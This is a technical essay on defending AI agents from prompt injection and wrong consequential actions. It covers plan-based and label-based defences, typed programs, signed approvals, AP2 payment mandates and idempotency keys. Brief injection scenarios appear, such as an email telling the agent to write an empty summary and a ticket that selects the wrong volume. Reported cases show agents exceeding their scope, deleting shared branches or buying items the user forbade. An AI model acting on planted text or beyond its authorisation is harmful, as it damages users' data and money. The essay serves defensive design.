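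*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded when there was no defence. CaMeL had the lowest rate of successful attacks, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The gap in completed tasks, 62.5 percentage points, is far too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

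A fixed plan also needs better tool documentation. An ordinary agent can adapt to what a tool returns, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the result before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, therefore added a full description of the output to every tool. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job. A team that has written types for its tools' inputs would have to write them for the outputs too.

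### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Even thorough documentation doesn't help a planner when the right next step depends on the contents of a document. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the planner can predict that the agent will have to read the file and then send money, but if the request is to "do what the ticket says", it can't write the plan until someone has read the ticket.

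Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo doesn't reveal this weakness because, by their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks need the agent to change its plan as it works. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require such changes, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, but a stronger model would still have to write its initial plan without knowing what a ticket contains.

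Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) count AgentDojo's tasks differently in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data is. By their classification, about 20 of the 97 tasks depend on the data. The counts probably differ because a plan can contain branches. A planner can write "If there is a meeting request, create an event" in advance, even though it leads to different calls for different emails.

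There is some evidence that branches let a plan written in advance handle many situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a desktop computer. The plans worked for many tasks if they included steps to verify the state of the screen, even though one might expect such agents to need a fresh look at the screen before every step. The researchers expect better models to make such plans work for more tasks, but they say that current benchmarks require less real-time reaction than people had assumed.

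### Checking CaMeL's plans before they run

CaMeL checks each tool call as the plan reaches it, so it can stop a plan halfway, after earlier steps have taken effect. It also has no natural way to express a rule about a whole sequence. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through them. The rule about incident tickets becomes

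AG(ticket created ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". If some path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan.

The researchers wrote seven rules for a security team and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows which rules each system can express, not how often either prevents harm. In a test with plans written by a model, a user in a hurry told the agent to skip the required approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan.

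Because many facts don't exist until the plan runs, CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and any path through the plan's branches and loops as possible, regardless of their conditions. Both choices can lead it to reject a safe plan. It could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools that change something. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies during execution.

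### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of the last one, rather than requiring a complete plan in advance. FIDES hides any untrusted text from the model. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

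When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}

Two rules use these labels. A consequential action may run only if the choice to take it, and every argument, came from trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data that went into it. A team can relax the first rule for a particular argument, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message while still requiring the recipient to come from trusted data.

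If the model simply read an untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email under a name such as `#read_emails_0` and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also have a quarantined model read the email and answer in a restricted format. To handle a possible meeting request, for example, the agent takes five steps:

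1. Fetch the emails, which stay hidden.
2. Have the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. Look at the answer.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model extract the details, which also stay hidden.
5. Pass the hidden details to the calendar.

The email's author can influence the agent's choice of steps by only one bit, a yes or a no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can reasonably allow this because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

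They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the absence of attacks:

| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
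| Ordinary | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four groups of tasks from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the checks on, so hiding untrusted text recovered only a small part of the loss. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, because o1 used the hidden variables more skilfully. It completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better still. But some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

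The perfect security result also needs some caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also left restricted answers, such as yes or no, out of the tested version because few tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well a one-bit limit works in practice.

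The labels also don't cover everything an attacker might learn. If an agent sends a message only when a confidential file contains a certain word, anyone who can observe the message learns something about the file, even though the message contains none of its text. FIDES doesn't prevent these indirect leaks, and doing so would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Later work has tried to recover some of the lost tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, a successor called Prudentia lets the user vouch for a piece of data or approve a single action.

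### Programs that have to pass a type checker

CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, whose types aren't fixed until a program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go. Zhou and colleagues instead use Haskell, where a function's type also records what kinds of effect it can have. They call the approach language-based agent control and their implementation ELBA. The agent acts by writing a Haskell program, and the type checker rejects an unsafe program before any of it runs.

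Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may only write entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. Two types enforce this:

- `Trusted Bib` is an entry from DBLP. Only the function that fetches entries can create one, and the function that writes to the file accepts nothing else.
- `BibIO` is a program that may search DBLP, fetch entries and write them to the file. The agent's program must have this type, so it can't contain Haskell's general command for writing files.

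The agent can still sort the entries, filter them or pick the earliest, since none of that affects anything outside the program. In 100 tests with Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, while an ordinary agent that wrote its own entries from web searches got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The types guarantee that an entry is genuine, but not that it is relevant to the user's topic.

Another of their libraries controls access to files. To open a file, a program needs a `Path`, a token that gives access to one folder and its contents; the file's name as text isn't enough. The library follows symbolic links at runtime and refuses any that lead outside the folder. A similar check that also covered Windows junctions would have addressed the cause of the 48,000-file deletion.

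An ELBA program can also read data and then call a new agent, which writes its own program in response. The new program has to meet the same policy or a stricter one. This lets the agent react to what it reads, which CaMeL's fixed plans can't do. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for well-typed programs also holds when agents write parts of them, as long as every part passes the type checker. The proof depends on the language's guarantees, so a faulty library or a badly chosen type would still let a harmful program through.

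ELBA enforces its information-flow rules while the program runs, using an existing Haskell library called LIO to track labels. A program can therefore pass the type checker and still stop partway if it tries to send something it shouldn't.

On the Slack tasks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of 21 with its policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took about three times as long. The four models resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even without policies, so those attacks no longer reveal much about a defence. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case, in which any sub-agent that read an attacker's text followed the instructions in it. In 735 trials per model, ELBA resisted every attack with its policies on, while 16% to 42% of attacks succeeded with them off, depending on the model. But the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

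Pact (Programmatic Agent Control Types), presented in June 2026, also treats an agent's plan as a typed program. Questions to people, tool calls and the model's reasoning steps all have types. The model can produce new types, sub-workflows and policies while the program runs, and Pact checks each against the surrounding program as soon as it appears. If a check fails, the model can repair the faulty part without restarting the whole task. Pact's developers report that this cuts the model's output to nearly a third and halves the running time, compared with programs that use ordinary assertions. They have also formally verified safety properties of the language, but they report no measurement of attacks stopped or wrong actions prevented.

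### When the specification is wrong

All these systems prove that a plan meets its specification, but someone has to write that specification. People can write one for a company's standing rules once and check it carefully, as He and colleagues did. A specification for a single task is harder to write because it has to come from the user's request.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether a model could derive it. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed list of requirement types, such as "this tool must run" or "this tool may run only after that one", and trusted software turned its choices into formulas. For 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the model listed exactly the tools that had to change something. Letting models write the formulas directly was less reliable. GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were entirely valid for only 12 tasks, mostly because it invented names.

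A score of 85 out of 97 would be too low for deleting data, and the test measured only which tools should run. For the request "delete the old staging volume", the correct answer would be that the agent must delete a staging volume, and a plan could meet this requirement by deleting either vol-17 or vol-18.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, then proves that the steps fit together. But a model writes those conditions from plain-language instructions, and the proof assumes that each step that uses a language model does what its postcondition says. If such a step is supposed to return an unused volume but returns vol-18, which is in use, the later steps follow logically from that result and delete the wrong data.

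### When untrusted text chooses among permitted values

Fixing the plan stops an outsider from adding a step, but the outsider may still influence the values the plan uses. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails and posts the summary to a colleague. One email could contain an instruction to write an empty summary. The plan stays the same, the recipient is correct, and the policy allows untrusted text in the message body, so the colleague receives a blank summary.

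Restricting the output format limits how much information an outsider can pass to the agent, but the outsider can still cause damage by influencing which value is chosen. A choice among k values carries at most log₂ k bits. If the agent asks a quarantined model to read the contractor's ticket and answer "vol-17" or "vol-18", the answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for a hidden instruction but enough to select the wrong volume. The user's request left open only which of the two volumes to use, and here the contractor's ticket determines that choice.

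A safer rule for consequential actions is that untrusted text may not influence the choice of target, even through a short list. The agent can then show the contractor's ticket to the user but can't act on it. The rule also blocks the deletion when the contractor is right, which is the same drawback seen in the tests of CaMeL and FIDES.

The labels also have to be accurate for each field. An inventory is a trusted source for a volume's environment and the date of its last write, because the provider's software records both. But if contractors can edit the inventory's description field, that field can contain untrusted text even though the database is trusted. FIDES can label fields separately, but someone has to know who can write to each one.

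Provenance can't reveal a mistake when the model used only trusted data. Suppose the user types "delete the old staging volume" and the model wrongly takes "old" to mean created first. Its choice of vol-18 depends only on the user's words and the inventory's dates, which are both trusted, and the plan deletes one staging volume and changes nothing else.

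## Tying a person's approval to the exact action

When a model wrongly picks vol-18 using trusted data and its plan breaks no rule, only the user can catch the mistake. Many systems therefore ask a person to approve consequential actions. Approval helps only if the person sees the action that will run and the software runs only that action.

### What a "yes" refers to

Suppose the agent in the invented account writes, "I found an old staging volume that nobody seems to need. Shall I delete it?", and the user types "yes". The harness receives a reply that doesn't specify an operation or an object. If the model decides which typed action that reply approves, the approval is no more reliable than the model's interpretation of the original request.

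The user's "yes" may refer to a summary that left out the backups, so the user never decided whether to delete them. It may also refer to an earlier version of the record. For example, the user approves a deletion that keeps the backups, but the agent then runs into an error and changes the record to delete them too. Or the message the user approved may describe vol-17, unused for three months, while the record names vol-18.

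Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up "old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server. The sample is small, but if a model built to judge consent makes this mistake, the agent's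 own model shouldn't decide what a "yes" covers.

### What approval rates show about attention

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same page. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop reading. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

Neither figure measures attention. If a user rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts, and 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the approval rate is 97% whether the 30 include all the dangerous commands or none of them. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some things closely. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

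An experiment in the later post is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that it allowed, so adding them to it would have helped very little. Both the classifier and the testers allowed 110 commands.

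The testers had none of their own data at risk, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also published the results to support making the classifier the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Fewer prompts would probably help, given how far attention fell over a session. But even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so prompts also have to be easier to judge. The study didn't test prompts that spell out a command's consequences, and how much they would help is unknown.

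Some users respond to fatigue by giving much broader consent. Sixty-two percent have used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many have rules that allow any command starting with `python`, which amounts to approving any Python program.

### Approving the deletion of vol-17

A stronger form of approval refers to one typed action and becomes invalid if anything in that action changes. For vol-17 it works like this:

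1. The harness freezes the proposed action. Software replaces the handle with the volume's permanent identifier and adds an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that it will accept only once.
2. Fixed code builds the approval screen from this record. The model writes none of the text, though its explanation can appear separately, labelled as the agent's.
3. The software computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that would be different if any field changed.
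4. The user approves in a place that the agent can't operate, such as a phone that asks for a fingerprint. The phone signs the hash with a private key.
5. The adapter recomputes the hash from the action that it is about to run. It checks the signature, the expiry time and the nonce, marks the nonce as used, and only then deletes the volume.

The frozen record might be:

```json
{
  "operation": "delete_staging_volume",
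  "volume":    "vol-17",
  "backups":   "keep",
  "shown":     {"size_gb": 200, "last_write": "2026-07-06",
                "latest_backup": "2026-10-05"},
  "expires":   "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
  "nonce":     "q8ZtR41x"
}
```

And the screen:

> Delete vol-17 permanently?
> Staging volume, 200 GB. Last write: 6 July 2026.
> Backups: kept. Latest: 5 October 2026.
> This approval works once and expires at 15:10.

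If the model had wrongly chosen vol-18, the second line would show that the last write was yesterday, and a user who meant the unused volume would have good reason to stop. The facts under `shown` come from the inventory. The record includes them to preserve what the user saw, in case of a dispute.

Write a for the approved record, C for a function that puts a record into one standard form, and H for the hash function. The adapter runs an action a′ only if

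H(C(a′)) = H(C(a))

and the other checks pass. The standard form is necessary because two JSON records can have the same fields in a different order, which would otherwise give different hashes.

| What happens after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The model changes `vol-17` to `vol-18` | Rejected, because the hash differs |
| The model changes `backups` to "delete" | Rejected, because the hash differs |
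| The harness writes the same fields in another order | Runs |
| The agent sends the approved call twice | The first runs and the second fails |
| The call arrives at 15:11 | Rejected as expired |
| A program writes to vol-17 at 15:05 | Runs, because the record is still the same |

The last row needs a separate check at the moment of execution, because the hash covers the record and not the volume itself.

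Anyone can compute a hash, so only a signature made with the person's private key ties the hash to that person. If the agent can also produce the signature, it doesn't show that the person approved the action. An "approve" button on a web page has the same problem, because an agent that controls the user's browser could click the button itself.

### What Bybit's signers could not see

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people's signatures, and the thieves obtained valid signatures from the authorized signers.

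Bybit managed the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had altered the page's code. The altered page showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent a different transaction to the hardware devices that held their keys. That transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices did not display it clearly enough to reveal the difference, so the signers relied on the web page.

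The signatures covered the exact transaction that ran, so a hash check like the one for vol-17 would have passed. The failure was in the approval screen. The attackers controlled the software that built it, just as a model controls what the user sees when it writes its own summary for the user to approve.

Ethereum, the network involved, has a standard that addresses part of this problem. Under EIP-712, which dates from 2017, people sign structured data with named and typed fields, where earlier wallets often asked them to sign a long string of meaningless characters. The wallet hashes three things together:

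hash = H(prefix ‖ domain separator ‖ hash of the message)

The symbol ‖ means that one piece follows another. The prefix is a fixed marker that distinguishes such data from an ordinary transaction. The domain separator is a hash, usually of the application's name and version, the network, and the address of the contract (a program on the network) that will check the signature. It prevents someone from reusing a signature in another application. The hash of the message also covers the names and types of its fields, so the same values under a different schema produce a different hash.

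The Bybit theft illustrates the limits of EIP-712, which Safe's transactions already followed. The typed message had a field for the address to call, a field called `operation`, and a field called `data`, which holds raw bytes. A normal transfer sets `operation` to 0, but the fraudulent transaction set it to 1, which lets another contract's code run with full access to the wallet's own storage. The bytes in `data` called a function named `transfer`, which in the attackers' contract replaced the wallet's program with theirs.

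A typed record with a free-form field has the same weakness as a tool call whose only argument is a shell command. Better screens would have helped, and a gate requiring `operation` to be 0 for routine transfers would have blocked this transaction regardless of what the signers saw.

EIP-712 also doesn't stop anyone from submitting the same signed message twice. The application has to add a nonce or some other protection.

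### From standing access to specific payments

The same problem is larger in payment systems, because the user, the agent, the shop and the payment service often belong to different organisations. Many of these systems rely on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password. The application receives an access token whose permissions, called scopes, are often as broad as "payments". In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel points out that a user may have granted such access weeks earlier, and that the token may still permit a purchase when the user has now asked the agent only to search.

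RFC 9396, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 under the title *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, lets an application ask for something narrower. The request carries a list called `authorization_details`, in which every entry has a type and the fields that belong to it. One of the standard's own examples, shortened here, is a payment:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
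  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50"},
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02..."}
}
```

The authorisation server, often the user's bank, can show these details to the user and issue a token for this payment alone. It has to refuse a request with an unknown type or with fields that don't fit the type. The payment service then compares each payment with the details attached to the token.

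The standard defines the general structure and leaves the types to each service, so one bank's payment type may lack a field that another's requires. A request may pass through the user's browser, where someone could alter it, so the standard requires applications to protect it if tampering is a concern. Each service decides whether a token can be used more than once. The details in this example describe only the payment, so the bank can confirm that the user approved €123.50 for Merchant A but not what the user expected to receive.

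### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It covers both the goods and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. (Descriptions of the first version call some of these records "cart" and "intent" mandates.)

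AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. A component called the trusted surface therefore shows the mandates to the user and obtains the signature, and it may not use a language model. When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, including the price.
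2. The agent assembles the two mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the hash in the checkout mandate with the current cart, then requests payment.

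If the price changes from $199 to $209 after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to refuse the order. This is the same procedure as for vol-17, except that several companies carry out the steps.

### Purchases with nobody present

The first version of AP2 supported purchases made while the user was present. Version 0.2 also specifies how an agent can buy something while the user is absent. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and sends both sets. The merchant and the credential provider then check whether the purchase falls within the limits.

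In the documentation's example, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of a particular women's sneaker from one merchant for up to $200 within one hour. The agent finds the pair for $199 and signs the closed mandates itself.

Suppose the open mandate allows one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The merchant has to match every item in the cart to a requirement, using each requirement only once. AP2 suggests treating this as a flow problem. Each requirement can send units up to its quantity, and only to items that satisfy it. The cart passes if the largest possible flow equals both the total quantity the user requested and the total quantity in the cart.

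| Cart | Largest flow | Requested | In cart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Rejected |
| Red shoes | 1 | 2 | 1 | Rejected |

Limits like these can cover only what the available fields can express. In another example from the documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Existing constraints cover the quantity and the price, but not "near the main stage", so the agent would have to list acceptable tickets by identifier, perhaps before they go on sale. A developer can define a new type of constraint but has to include an algorithm for evaluating it, which means somebody must decide how many metres count as "near". A merchant who is unsure can also ask the user to return and confirm the purchase.

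The documentation contains an error in units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but a short example sets it to 100.50. Taken literally, this value is either invalid or a limit of about one dollar.

AP2's single-use rule is weaker than it should be. An agent may not present a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But that rule binds the shopping agent, which AP2 regards as a potential attacker. The specification permits the payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. A credential provider that wants the protection of the vol-17 procedure should always reject them.

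The signature may also come from the company that provides the agent, since AP2 allows that company to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The documentation's sneaker example appears to use such a key. Merchants can verify the signature, but if the user and the company later disagree about what the user approved, the company itself will have signed the main evidence.

### The move to FIDO, and Verifiable Intent

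In spring 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are continuing to standardise it. According to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, FIDO received Verifiable Intent at the same time. Mastercard developed that specification with Google.

Verifiable Intent builds a similar chain of signatures. The card issuer or another institution vouches for the user's key, the user signs the limits of the task, and the agent signs its final choice. Anyone who checks a purchase can trace the agent's choice back to the user. The first link helps establish who signed, because it connects the key to a real customer. Like AP2, Verifiable Intent shows each company only the parts that company needs. The chain still relies on a structured version of what the user wanted, so a mistake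 in that version passes through every later link.

### "Find, but do not buy"

Luitel's article tests such systems with a case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

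He lists five conditions for settling such a dispute: a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task; limits specific to that task; a way to connect the records of the whole transaction; a check before each action; and records that reveal later alterations. The outcome for the shirt depends on which of these are in place:

| Arrangement | Can the agent buy the shirt? |
|---|---|
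| Standing OAuth token that permits purchases | Yes |
| Token limited to searching, under RFC 9396 | No, unless the agent also holds a broader token |
| AP2, user present | Only if the user approves the cart on the trusted surface |
| AP2, user absent, no open mandate | No |
| AP2, user absent, older open mandate that covers the shirt | Yes |
| AP2, agent turns the request into "buy" and the user signs | Yes |

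For a purchase made through AP2, the merchant must have a valid checkout mandate before completing it. The article's headline, that AP2 is "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve, is therefore too strong for these purchases. The user doesn't need a separate "do not buy" mandate, because the absence of a checkout mandate already rules out the purchase. The headline is fair if the merchant also accepts ordinary orders through a saved account, because the agent can then bypass AP2.

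An older mandate can also authorize a purchase that conflicts with the user's current instruction. Suppose that last week the user let the agent buy a shirt from this shop for up to $30, and the mandate hasn't expired. The user means today's instruction to override it, but the merchant receives only the mandate. Under AP2, the agent chooses which open mandate applies. A short expiry reduces the risk, and linking each mandate to a single task would largely remove it.

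In the last row, every check succeeds and the shirt is still unwanted. The signature proves that the user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf, authorised a purchase of up to $30, but not that those terms correctly translated the sentence. AP2 explicitly leaves out how the agent determines what the user wants, and neither mandate's schema has a field for the user's own words.

Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, convert it into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show the user those limits before the agent starts. Keeping the request with the signed record would let an investigator find a mistranslation afterwards, but to prevent one, the user has to notice that the screen shows a purchase when the request was for a search. Anthropic's testers suggest that many people would miss this, although a payment screen with a price may get more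 attention than a shell command that follows dozens of others.

### What S. 5051 would require

Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is still pending. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its main requirements:

- Large online platforms would have to let users delegate their access to an agent of their choice, on the same terms as the users themselves.
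- Companies that provide such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing, and keep real-time records that others can audit. They could not use the data for advertising.
- NIST would identify or develop standards for delegation that is limited in scope, verifiable and revocable, and for verifying an agent's identity and actions.

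Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that the June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers.

The duty to follow instructions would cover the shirt example, and the FTC could seek penalties from a provider whose agent ignored an instruction. But Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Even if the provider kept a perfect log of the instruction not to buy, the retailer would still receive an order with nothing attached to show that the user had forbidden it.

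The bill also doesn't determine when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs much more than expected. If the user had signed a mandate with a price limit, the hotel could check the booking against that limit. Without one, the bill leaves open whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should pay the difference.

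## Carrying out the action once, and undoing it where possible

A correct, permitted and approved action can still do damage when the software carries it out. A signed approval fixes which action the adapter may run, but not the state of the volume when the action runs. It also doesn't help an agent whose request succeeded but whose reply was lost.

### Two failures after approval

Take the approved deletion of vol-17 again, which expires at 15:10:

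| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:00 | The user approves the deletion. The screen gives the last write as 6 July. |
| 15:03 | A colleague restarts an old test program that uses vol-17. |
| 15:05 | The program writes new results to the volume. |
| 15:06 | The adapter finds the signature, expiry time and nonce valid, and deletes vol-17. |

The latest backup is two days old, so the new results are gone. Programmers call the interval between the approval and the deletion a gap between time of check and time of use. Permissions can also change during the gap, for example if at 15:04 the company withdraws the user's right to delete volumes.

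Payments can go wrong in another way. Suppose the agent pays invoice 881, a supplier's bill for $400:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The agent requests the payment. |
| 15:00:02 | The payment service sends $400. |
| 15:00:03 | The service replies, but a network fault destroys the reply. |
| 15:00:30 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout. |
| 15:00:35 | The agent requests the payment again. |
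| 15:00:37 | The service sends another $400. |

Repeating the request was a reasonable guess. If the original request had never reached the service, giving up would have left the supplier unpaid.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, uses this case to separate two properties of a tool. A tool is callable if an agent can send it a valid request. It is operable if its interface also gives the agent what it needs to continue safely when something goes wrong. Let h be the history in which the payment went through and h′ the one in which the request never arrived. Write Γ for what the agent can observe and A for the set of safe next steps. The agent is stuck when

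Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

An agent can get the same timeout whether or not its action was carried out. It needs to stop if the action was carried out and try again if it wasn't. A stronger model may guess right more often, but no model can guarantee the right step from the timeout alone.

The interface can solve this problem by providing evidence that distinguishes the two histories, such as a receipt, or by making one next step safe in both, so that the agent doesn't need to know what happened.

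### A version number for vol-17

A version number protects the deletion from changes after the approval:

1. The storage service raises vol-17's version number whenever the volume changes.
2. When the harness freezes the proposed action, it copies the current version, say 41, into the record that the user approves.
3. The adapter sends that number along with the deletion.
4. The service compares it with the current version and deletes the volume only if the two are equal. The comparison and the deletion form one indivisible step.

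In the timeline, the write at 15:05 raises the version to 42, so the service refuses the deletion. The user can then look at the new date and decide again. The agent must not simply fetch the new version number and resubmit, because the check would then never stop anything.

The service has to compare the versions itself. If the adapter reads the version, finds 41 and then sends an ordinary deletion, a program can write to the volume between the check and the deletion.

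The version number also has to change whenever the facts behind the decision change. A service might count changes to a volume's settings but not to its data, so the write at 15:05 would leave the version at 41. Without a suitable version number, the adapter can detach the volume so that no program can write to it, look up the last write, and delete the volume only if the date still matches. If the date doesn't match, the adapter can easily reattach the volume.

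A version number can also track too many kinds of change. If it increases whenever someone edits a label, the service will refuse deletions unnecessarily, and users will get used to approving the same action twice.

A version number says nothing about the user's own rights, so the gate should evaluate the policy again just before execution.

### Paying invoice 881 once

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and perform it only once. For the payment it works like this:

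1. The harness creates a key when the user approves the payment, such as `invoice-881-full`, and stores it with the approved record.
2. The adapter sends the same key with every attempt.
3. The service looks for the key in a durable record, meaning one that survives a crash. If the key is new, the service stores it with a hash of the request, makes the payment and stores the result.
4. If the key is already there with a result, the service returns that result and pays nothing.

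Suppose the company's account holds $1,000:

| | Balance without a key | Balance with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After the first request, whose reply is lost | $600 | $600 |
| After the second request | $200 | $600 |
| What the agent finally receives | A receipt for the second payment | A receipt for the first payment |

In both cases the agent's log contains one timeout followed by one success. Without a key, the duplicate may go unnoticed until someone compares the log with the bank statement.

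The key prevents a repeated action only if it stays the same across attempts, so the model shouldn't write it. A key that is too broad, such as the supplier's name and the month, would block a second genuine invoice. If a request arrives with a known key but a different amount, the service should refuse it. The service also has to keep each key for longer than anyone might retry the request.

The one-time nonce in a signed approval also stops a second payment, even if the first one did not go through. If the original request never arrived, the supplier stays unpaid until the user approves the payment again. With a key, the adapter can safely repeat the request under the same approval.

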